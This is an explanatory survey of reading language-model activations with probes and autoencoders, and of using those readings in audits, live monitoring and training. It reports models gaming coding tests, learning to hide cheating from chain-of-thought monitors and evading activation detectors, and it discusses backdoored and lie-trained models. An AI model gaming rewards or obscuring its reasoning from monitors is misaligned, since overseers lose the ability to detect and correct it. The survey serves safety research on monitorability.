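# How readings of a language model's internal activations are used in auditing, monitoring and training

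## Reading a language model's activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce an answer by repeating that prediction, one piece at a time. To make each prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. These don't appear in the answer, but anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them. For about a decade, researchers have trained small classifiers on activations to find out what they encode. More recently, developers have used such readings to inspect a model before release, judge a single answer, monitor conversations in service, and supply labels or rewards during training. The same classifier can be used for all of these purposes, but how much its score can be trusted depends on the purpose, because in some cases the model, or the process that trains it, can adapt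 to the score.

Methods that read or change activations, weights or gradients are called white-box methods. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs.

### Tokens, layers and activations

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "in" comes to include information from "New" and "Orleans". A small network then transforms each token's vector separately. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last token's vector at the last layer, and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability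 and "aardvark" a low one.

Both steps add their output to the vector and leave the old content in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), therefore describes the vector after any layer as the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running total is the residual stream, and most of the detectors discussed below read it. As a result of this adding, information can remain in the stream after it is no longer needed.

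Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments, has 80 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 8,192 numbers for every token. A 100-token answer therefore yields 8,000 vectors, and anyone who builds a detector has to choose which of them to use.

### A linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as dishonesty, from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

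p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and training produced w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. An answer with h = (2, 1) gets a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so p = 0.73. An answer with h = (0.5, 1.5) gets −1.75, so p = 0.15. A third, with h = (3, 0.5), gets 3, so p = 0.95. The probe flags an answer when p is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 it flags the first and third answers, and with 0.9 it flags only the third. On a plot of the two numbers, each threshold is a straight line with the flagged answers on one side, and raising the threshold shifts the line without changing its slope.

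To find w and b, researchers collect texts with known labels, run the model over them, store the activations, and adjust w and b until the predictions fit the labels. The language model itself does not change. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, fitted a separate linear probe at each of six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the network. A method that needs less compute skips the fitting and sets w to the average activation over the dishonest examples minus the average over the honest ones.

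Researchers also have to choose which tokens to read activations from. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) scored every token of a response and took the mean. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also built a probe for use after the response ends. They asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and the probe read the activations at its yes or no.

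### Measuring a detector

A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a case raises both, so either rate means little without the other. Both also depend on how the threshold was set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who published a widely used deception probe in 2025, reported a true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across answers, although the described method first averages the scores within each answer. With the threshold corrected, the true positive rate fell to 73.2%.

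Even at the corrected rates, a detector raises more false alarms than it catches lies when lies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, it catches 73 of the lies and raises 999 false alarms.

The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the detector ranks everything backwards. A detector with a respectable AUC can still be useless as an alarm if its threshold is in the wrong place. This happened to the Goldowsky-Dill probe on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to conceal something. Its median AUC was 0.75, but its balanced accuracy (the mean of the true positive rate and the share of good cases left unflagged) was 0.52, barely better than chance.

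A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the property actually occurs. For example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should have the property. A detector can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. This matters little if someone only wants to find the ten worst transcripts, but a great deal if a training process uses the probabilities directly.

### Other ways to read activations

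Averaging a linear probe's scores over an answer weights every token equally. If only one token in 500 indicates that a date is invented, it barely affects the average. An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It computes a relevance number for each token's activation, converts these numbers into weights that sum to one, and scores the weighted combination. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, chose attention probes to detect hallucinations because whether a claim is made up depends on the text around it. An attention probe has more parameters than a linear probe, so it can more easily overfit its training data.

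A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once. Each entry is a candidate feature, where a feature is a direction or pattern in activations that corresponds to a concept. The entries have no names, so a person or another model has to work out what the texts that activate each one most strongly have in common. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that coverage has unpredictable gaps. The lack of a dictionary entry for deception is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

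A third family of methods translates activations into sentences. One approach trains a language model to answer questions about an activation, using examples in which the experimenters know what the activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, train without such examples. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards a close match. Their systems recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may include a king who does not appear in the text. Barez and colleagues worry that the question-answering type may reconstruct the original prompt and guess from that, so a fluent answer may not reflect anything beyond the input. Sentences are useful to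 an investigator looking for hypotheses, but they must be converted into a number before they can be compared with a threshold or used as a reward.

### Decodable, used, believed

A probe with 99% accuracy is evidence only that the label can be decoded from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, warns that a complex probe may infer features that the network itself does not use, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the same distinction between information being available and being causally used. The standard control for decodability is to train the same probe on random labels. If it scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success comes from its own capacity to memorise. Failure is even harder to interpret, because a probe that finds nothing is poor evidence that nothing is there, as *Representation in large language models*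 (2025) points out.

Whether the model uses the information is a causal question, so answering it requires changing the activations. One test erases the probe's direction by replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. In the two-number example, this turns (2, 1) into roughly (1.08, 1.62), and every activation now gets the same probe score. If the model's behaviour changes, it was probably using the erased information. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, so unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the information was unused. Steering instead adds a chosen vector to the activations to push behaviour in some direction. Success is evidence of causal influence, though the added vector may disturb several features at once and produce its effect in an unintended way.

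Simple probes have detected the triggered behaviour of deliberately backdoored models with an AUC above 99%. In their survey, Barez and colleagues accept that this kind of detection requires only that the information be present in the activations, but they also list "evaluating alignment or safety" among the inappropriate uses of probing results. The two positions are compatible if a probe's flag is treated only as a reason to investigate further.

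The most demanding claim about a reading is that it shows what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. A direction that separates true from false sentences about cities may meet the accuracy criterion on that topic and none of the others. In practice most researchers infer belief from behaviour. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie. This definition is workable but imperfect, since Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that a prompt meant to induce lying can instead seem to change what the model believes.

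Training a model to lie raises the same difficulty, because the model may only have learned an automatic response. Cooney and colleagues looked for beliefs that carry over to other tasks. They trained models to hold, and to deny holding, a belief about the user's gender, then asked for translations into languages whose grammar depends on that gender. The better of their two base models behaved consistently with the hidden belief in 78% of these cases. They concede that this approach is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires already having detected the lie by some means. The test cases therefore lean towards detectable lies.

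### Why a sincere mistake should pass

Ren and colleagues define inaccuracy as a gap between belief and fact, and lying as a gap between statement and belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement. By these definitions, a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle and states it when asked is inaccurate but not dishonest, so a dishonesty probe should not flag it. The probe should flag a model that knows the right date and gives another. Strictly speaking, it should also flag a model that believes the wrong date but happens to state the right one while trying to mislead.

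A probe cannot flag every falsehood, because the activations do not contain the truth on questions the model cannot answer. True-or-false labels can therefore substitute for honest-or-dishonest labels only on questions the model can answer, so Cooney and colleagues kept only those that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. A hallucination probe has a different purpose and should react to a doubtful date, provided the model's activations reflect the uncertainty.

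Existing lie-detection probes often track something other than truthfulness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. For example, the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and replies either "(13)" or "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the published probes they tried scored an AUC below 0.4, meaning they tended to rank the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. One lie detector scored an AUC of 0.906 when the false answers came from role-played characters such as a flat-earther, but only 0.032 on the formatting test. It had apparently learned to detect compliance, which goes together with honesty in most training data. The group's own probe scored 1.0, as expected, because its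 training examples included correct answers that disobey instructions. This result shows that a probe can be trained to handle a known confounder, but leaves open whether it would handle unknown ones.

### How training can take in a score

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model example answers and adjusts its weights to make each token of those answers more likely. A detector can affect this training only through the choice of examples.

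Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. In symbols, training increases

log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

where π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the reference. Whatever marks the pairs decides what the model learns, and a detector can do the marking.

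In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's advantage. Four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the update makes the first more likely and the last less likely. If a probe gives all four answers the same score, that score doesn't affect the update, because only differences within the group count.

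Most such training adds a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from a reference model's. A larger penalty keeps the policy closer to its earlier behaviour, even when moving further away would increase reward. The penalty applies to output probabilities and doesn't directly constrain activations.

A probe can read the activations of a separate model instead of those of the model being trained (the policy). Prasad and colleagues computed rewards from a frozen reader, an unchanging copy of the original model that processes the policy's text. Updates to the policy's weights can then affect the score only by changing what the policy writes.

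Strictly speaking, a detector only produces the score, while a monitor includes both the detector and what someone does with the score. The table lists the uses that the following sections examine.

| Use | What is judged | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A finished model, across many prompts | Investigators weigh it with other evidence before a decision on release or repair |
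| Scoring an answer | One answer, or several candidates for the same prompt | It accompanies the answer, or picks the winner, as in best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one |
| Monitoring in service | Each live exchange with users | Above a threshold it triggers a block, a closer check or a human review |
| Labelling | Candidate answers for a training set | It decides which answer counts as preferred, and a later stage trains on that choice |
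| Reward | Answers that the policy samples during reinforcement learning | It enters the reward and so changes the policy's weights |
| Intervention during training | Activations, gradients or training examples | It selects what to alter or remove; some methods use only the detector's direction and compute no score |

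## When a monitor becomes an optimisation target

A monitor's score becomes an optimisation target when some process adapts to it and so changes what the score measures. A probe that was accurate when it was fitted can then become misleading. Suppose a developer runs a dishonesty probe over a finished model's answers and only records the results. This changes neither the model nor the probe's accuracy. If the developer instead subtracts the probe's score from the reward in reinforcement learning, later versions of the model will probably score lower. The drop could mean that they are more honest, or that they now produce text or activations on which the probe works less well.

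### Four questions about a score

A monitor can become an optimisation target to varying degrees. To judge how far this has happened, it helps to ask who receives the monitor's score, what process adapts to it, how much information that process receives, and whether anyone refits the monitor as the process adapts.

A score has an effect only when a person or program acts on it. An investigator may read it in a report, a filter may compare it with a threshold, and a training program may add it to a loss. A user may learn of it indirectly, by getting a refusal. These responses often change the model's weights, but they can also change which of two candidate models is chosen, how the developer sets up training, or what the user writes next. A filter on live traffic, for example, changes the messages users send but not the weights.

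The amount of information an optimiser gets about a monitor depends on how the monitor's score is used. For a linear probe, the derivative of the score with respect to an activation is the probe's weight vector times a scalar. One backward pass therefore gives the whole direction that lowers the score, which is 8,192 numbers at a layer of Llama 3.3 70B. A reward gives one number per answer. A preference label gives at most one bit per pair, and picking the best of eight answers gives at most three bits. A decision on whether to release a model gives one bit, perhaps a few times a year. Even these small amounts accumulate, so a developer who keeps the lowest-scoring model in every generation is slowly selecting for low scores.

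Refitting means retraining the detector on the current model's activations. If the detector isn't refitted, the model's representations may shift during training until the detector becomes inaccurate, even if nothing pushed them in that direction. Refitting adjusts the detector to these shifts, but the model then trains against a series of detectors.

### How pressure reaches the model

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, separate two effects of a penalty on a detector's score. In simplified form, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes answer y and s(y) the detector's score for it. The average score is

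C = Σ π(y) s(y)

with the sum running over all possible answers. When the detector reads the policy's own activations, both π and s depend on the policy's weights, and the product rule gives

∇C = E[s(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

where E is the average over answers that the policy writes. The term with ∇log π changes how often the policy writes each answer. The term with ∇s changes the activations that the policy computes for a given answer, and so the score, while the wording stays the same.

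When training lowers a detector's average score, a developer who sees only that average cannot tell whether the policy is cheating less or its cheating is getting lower scores. Suppose a policy cheats in 40% of its answers, and the detector gives each of those a score of 0.9 and honest answers a score of 0, so the average is 0.36. Training can halve that average by halving the cheating rate (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18), or by leaving the rate at 40% and lowering the score of each cheating answer to 0.45 (0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18).

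Backpropagating through the detector uses both terms of the gradient. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score enters the reward as a number with no gradient attached, so only the ∇log π term remains. This removes the direct gradient pressure on the activations, but Fel and colleagues point out that each update still changes the policy's weights, and therefore the activations that the detector reads. The score of a fixed answer can drift as a side effect. It stays constant only if nobody refits the detector and the detector reads a frozen copy of the model, as in the hallucination work by Prasad and colleagues.

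A monitor can become an optimisation target through selection alone, without any gradient. In best-of-n sampling, the model's weights don't change, but the user receives the answer that scored best, and that score may be good because of an error in the detector. Similarly, a developer who trains five versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest deception score may be choosing a version whose score is low because of a detector error. When a detector's score determines the preferred answer in a DPO pair, training on that pair also changes the weights.

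Developers' own revisions can also put optimisation pressure on a monitor, and this is easier to overlook. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), GPT-4o monitored a reasoning model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers, during training. The model discovered two ways of cheating on coding tasks that worked in nearly all of the environments. Staff noticed each one and patched the bugs that allowed it, and the cheating rate fell. The monitor's score was not part of the reward. Still, if developers patch only the cheats that a monitor catches, the ones it misses continue to earn reward. The accompanying technical paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues), raises this possibility but reports no empirical evidence of it so far. The monitor read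 text rather than activations, but patching only the cheats that a probe catches would create the same pressure.

Users adapt as well. When a filter blocks a request, the user may rephrase it, give up or go elsewhere, so the requests the filter receives after six months differ from those its builders tested it on. If users see the model's reasoning and rate its replies, and the developer trains on the ratings, their reactions to the reasoning also influence how the model reasons.

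### Nanda's list of ways to use internals in training

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave a list of the training methods under dispute in February 2026, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. It has four entries:

1. Adding some function of the model's internals, such as a probe score, to the loss and differentiating through it.
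2. Adding a probe score to the reward in reinforcement learning, with no gradient through the probe.
3. Altering the internals during training, for example by adding a steering vector or removing the direction of an unwanted concept.
4. Doing any of these while regularly retraining the probe or other tool.

The list covers only training, so it leaves out selection between finished models, developers' patches and users. Altering the internals differs from the other items because it may involve no score for the model to learn to lower. Even without a score, training may change what the chosen direction represents.

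Nanda worries less about putting a probe in the reward than in the loss, because a loss provides strong gradients for breaking the probe. One commenter on his post expected the opposite, that backpropagating through one probe would most likely break only that probe, whereas reinforcement learning would teach the model something that defeats many probes at once. Both positions make sense given the formula above, because the ∇s term is tailored to one weight vector, while a change in what the policy writes affects every detector that reads the text. Nanda replied that he would rather have someone run the experiment.

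Regularly retraining the probe worries him more than either. He guesses that fitting a new probe every hundred steps would produce a model whose representations are hard to probe by any means, whereas after training against a frozen probe, one can probably just train another. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is evidence against this guess. In that study, the frozen probes failed, while the continuously updated ones improved behaviour and left the property linearly decodable.

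### The argument against training on detectors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the central worry in *AGI Ruin* (2022): optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts optimises partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He wrote that developers should train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on the interpretability technique used to study that method, because they rely on that technique to find out that the model is misbehaving.

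Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some misbehaviour does not show in a model's outputs, so developers need a detector that reads how the model produced them.
2. Any available detector misses some of the misbehaviour.
3. A penalty on the detector's score therefore favours undetected misbehaviour as well as good behaviour.
4. Under enough pressure, training arrives at undetected misbehaviour.
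5. The developers then cannot see the problem, because training has spoiled the detector they would have used to look for it.
6. So they should keep the detector out of training.

Few people dispute that detectors miss cases, as most of the published lie probes did on the formatting test. It follows almost automatically that penalising what a detector flags favours undetected misbehaviour as well as good behaviour. But this reasoning applies to any imperfect detector, including a human rater who reads only outputs, and it does not establish in what proportions training produces the two.

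Whether training will produce undetected misbehaviour is an empirical question. Fel and colleagues note that training can teach a model to evade activation detectors, meaning that the unwanted behaviour continues while the detector's score falls. Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss, so "evade" does not imply intent. Whether evasion also happens when the developer only wants better behaviour depends on the set-up.

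Mowshowitz was writing about an OpenAI experiment on chains of thought. OpenAI lowered a model's reward on coding tasks whenever a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The model completed more tasks honestly and cheated less often than an unpenalised baseline, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. At low levels of optimisation the penalty only improved the model's behaviour, and the hidden cheating came later in training. Mowshowitz's explanation is that a model that starts out getting caught first learns not to cheat, because that solution is easy to find. Cheating that fools the monitor earns more reward, but the model finds it only under much more optimisation pressure.

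This is good evidence for the argument about written reasoning, but it applies less directly to activations. OpenAI gave the monitor in the experiment only the model's reasoning, not its actions, to study this kind of supervision in isolation. The model could therefore leave a plan out of its reasoning and still carry it out in code that the monitor never received. A probe reads some of the activations from which the model computes its next token, and it is less clear how easily training can change those activations while the behaviour continues.

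If a monitor stops working, how much developers can still detect depends on their other detectors. Nanda argues that interpretability includes many techniques, which need not all fail together. If linear probes fail, non-linear ones may still work, and so may tools that translate activations into sentences. He also doubts that developers have much to lose, since in February 2026 he knew of no lie detector that he trusted and regarded the use of interpretability in Anthropic's published safety evaluations as experimental.

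A commenter gave what is probably the best reply to Nanda. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought, and one who has made the chain of thought unreliable can still check the activations, but one who has trained on the activations has nothing further upstream to check. The commenter also thought that laboratories would assume a useful technique was harmless until somebody proved otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that if such damage occurs, outsiders can easily do the research to show it. That seems right for open models, but outsiders cannot probe a company's unreleased ones.

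The rule to train only on outputs also offers less protection than it appears to. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that a penalty from a monitor that sees only outputs can still make a model's reasoning unreadable to monitors. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise to safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces that reasoning. Mowshowitz likewise expects training pressure to reach the reasoning indirectly. If some pressure always gets through, the rule can only limit it, and the practical task is to find out how much a given detector can withstand.

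### How robust the detector has to be

A small example shows what that depends on. Suppose the reward for an answer is its task score minus L times its detector score, where the developer chooses L. Visible cheating scores 1 on the task and 0.9 on the detector, undetected cheating scores 1 and 0.1, and honest work scores 0.9 and 0. The last column of the table shows what happens if honest work fails the task completely.

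| L | Visible cheating | Undetected cheating | Honest work, task score 0.9 | Honest work, task score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 12 | −9.8 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

If honest work scores 0.9 on the task, it earns more reward than visible cheating once L exceeds about 0.11. It earns more than undetected cheating only when 1 − 0.1L falls below 0.9, which requires L to exceed 1. Between these values, cheating that the detector barely registers earns the highest reward, which is the outcome Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz warn about. A developer who picked L = 0.5 and trained for long enough could see the average detector score fall from 0.9 to 0.1 with no reduction in cheating.

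If honest work scores 0 on the task, perhaps because faulty tests reject every correct program, then 1 − 0.1L must be below 0, so L must exceed 10. In general, L must exceed the task advantage of cheating divided by the detector's margin, which is its score for the least detectable cheating minus its score for honest work. With L = 2, the margin must therefore exceed 0.05 if honest work earns 0.9 on the task, and 0.5, ten times as much, if honest work earns nothing.

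Nanda thinks some uses of internals in training may be safe, mainly because gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. If a model can do well only by breaking the developer's intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model has another way of doing well, the intervention only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to adopt, which he calls "a much lower bar". He reports that a method he worked on, which removes concepts during fine-tuning, seems to work somewhat for this reason. He calls the idea "not fighting backprop", a phrase he takes from Goodfire. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two of Goodfire's leaders has a similar title, *Don't Fight Backprop*.

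His argument applies best to tasks that a model can nearly solve honestly. A model can usually admit that it doesn't know a date instead of inventing one, and it loses little by doing so. It has no such alternative on a coding task that it can pass only by cheating, so a detector in the reward has to deter the cheating on its own.

Raising L can't make up for a poor detector. If false alarms bring honest work's average detector score to 0.1, the margin in the example is zero and no value of L is enough to favour honest work. If honest work averages 0.2, undetected cheating has the better detector score, and raising L favours it further. The margin also depends on the least detectable cheating that training will find. Nobody knows in advance how that cheating will score, so the 0.1 assumed for it is the least certain number in the example.

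The table shows which behaviour gets the highest reward, but training may take a long time to reach that behaviour, or never reach it. Suppose L is 0.5 and GRPO samples four answers, two with visible cheating and two honest. The rewards are 0.55, 0.55, 0.9 and 0.9, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The update moves the policy towards honesty, even though undetected cheating would get a reward of 0.95, because no sample contained any. If undetected cheating replaces one of the honest answers, the advantages become about −1 for each visible cheat, +0.86 for the honest answer and +1.13 for the undetected cheating. Both of the last two become more likely, the cheating slightly more so. This fits the order of events that Mowshowitz described, in which honest work gains early and undetected cheating catches up if the run is long enough and the policy ever samples it.

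### If reward cannot reshape what the detector reads

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. But *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which he published in February 2026, argues that a different kind of system could avoid the problem, and that the human brain is one such system.

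People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they cannot see or hear the friend. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward signal responds to particular activity within a learned model of the world. In effect, a detector reads a person's beliefs and its score enters the reward, the arrangement Mowshowitz forbids. Yet people do not generally lose the ability to recognise that their friends are suffering.

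His explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. Prediction errors correct the beliefs, and reward adjusts the desires. In his deliberately simple model, the desires are a linear function that scores how good a thought or plan seems. The detector reads the beliefs and influences the reward, but no gradient runs from the reward back into the representations that the detector reads.

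A sales agent of this design might have a detector for the belief "this sentence will mislead the customer". When the detector fires, the reward falls and the agent comes to want to say the sentence less. The belief remains because the reward cannot erase it and the agent needs it to predict what the customer will do.

Byrnes doubts that language models separate beliefs from desires in this way, and calls the separation "a huge disanalogy between LLMs and brains". Ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model can adjust any weight that affects the output, including the weights that produce the activations a probe reads. He therefore considers the straightforward version of such training almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He would make an exception if interpretability became thorough enough to reveal every problematic thought, but thinks this is unlikely. His account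 of the brain can be disputed as neuroscience, but his argument depends only on the separation, which an engineer could in principle build into a system whether or not brains have it.

In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes considers an agent whose beliefs already contain two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that does not. Prediction errors do not push the agent towards the undetected plan, and would not create it if it were missing. But if the agent happens to try that plan, the reward makes it more likely to try it again. A plan that only partly evades the detector may also earn a little extra reward, and the agent could then improve on it step by step. This also happened in the group of four answers above, where undetected cheating received the largest advantage as soon as one sample contained it. Separating beliefs from desires removes the ∇s term from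 the formula but leaves the ∇log π term. Byrnes still regards the design as much less obviously doomed than the same training on a language model, because the reward cannot directly manipulate what the system has learned about the world.

A frozen reader is the closest match to this design in current language-model training, because reward cannot change how it computes activations from text. Byrnes's correction still applies, since the policy can drift towards text that the frozen copy happens to score well. Unlike his imagined system, the reader shows only what the frozen copy computes when it reads the text, which may differ from what the policy computed while writing it.

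A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested another possibility, which is to let detector-based rewards update only the weights responsible for desires. This would use gradient routing, a technique that restricts which weights a given training signal can update. The commenter added that nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, whether developers could create them without making the model less capable, or whether training would still optimise against the detector indirectly.

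## Auditing a finished model

In an audit, investigators judge a model after training, using scores that are not part of the training objective. Auditing therefore puts less optimization pressure on a detector than any other use does, unless developers retrain the model because of a finding or choose between candidate models by their audit results.

Audits are difficult because auditors often look for a problem that nobody has described yet, whereas a filter on live traffic checks for a known list of violations. The model may also behave better on the auditors' prompts than it would in normal use, because the prompts look like tests.

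### From a suspicion to a finding

Auditors form a hypothesis about the model, read its activations for evidence of it, change something to see whether the behaviour changes too, and then look for confirmation that does not depend on the reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases that roughly followed these steps. Anthropic used their method, which translates activations into text, in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

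Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. The researchers translated activations from five such transcripts into text descriptions and counted mentions of languages. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model wrote any of it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian case, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". These results led them to suspect that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with an answer in the original language, and they confirmed this by finding such examples in the training data.

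In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, which could be deception. The descriptions did refer to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not earlier. The researchers concluded that the model had registered a discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graph indicated that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool, and had relied on that more than on the tool's result. A dishonesty probe might have flagged this transcript, but its score alone could not have shown whether the model had planned to deceive or had only registered a discrepancy.

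The intervention step can also change the activations themselves. In a toy experiment, the system prompt showed that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions of its activations so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random vector. Since the edit only replaced "reward" with "penalty", it could not have worked just by promoting the words it inserted. However, small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour, which did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

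### How an activation becomes text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two copies of the model, one to describe an activation h in words and one to rebuild h from the description. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token, and the software replaces that token's vector with h. The verbaliser then writes a description of four or five short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, and a final linear map turns its last vector into an estimate ĥ of h.

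Training tries to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − mean ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average produced a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

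The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning that rewards smaller reconstruction error. This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text did turn into gibberish while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation, which alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A KL penalty then discouraged the verbaliser from drifting away from ordinary prose. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French worsened reconstruction only slightly, which is evidence against a private code.

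The preparation also introduces a bias. To get the summaries, the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of the text, and they acknowledge that its guesses affect the descriptions in unknown ways.

### Invented explanations

A description can identify an activation without describing it correctly, much as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Reconstruction tests whether the activation can be recovered from the text, which may be possible even when the text is false.

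Some experiments support this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system that Chalnev built independently. That system's descriptions picked the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) flipped each main claim in a description and checked the effect on the reconstruction score. It concludes that a released NLA for the open model Qwen 2.5 7B passes the reconstruction test on the gist of its descriptions, but that the individual claims are not reliable. It proposes training the target model so that certain facts are easier to decode, which would not help someone who has to audit a finished model.

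Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a slightly better result in a related test. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy for checking single claims. They also found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore looked for repeated themes in the descriptions.

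These rules may not hold for descriptions of a model's plans, such as a plan to mislead a grader, where auditors need them most. The researchers derived the rules from claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading the text, but a claim about a plan can't be checked that way.

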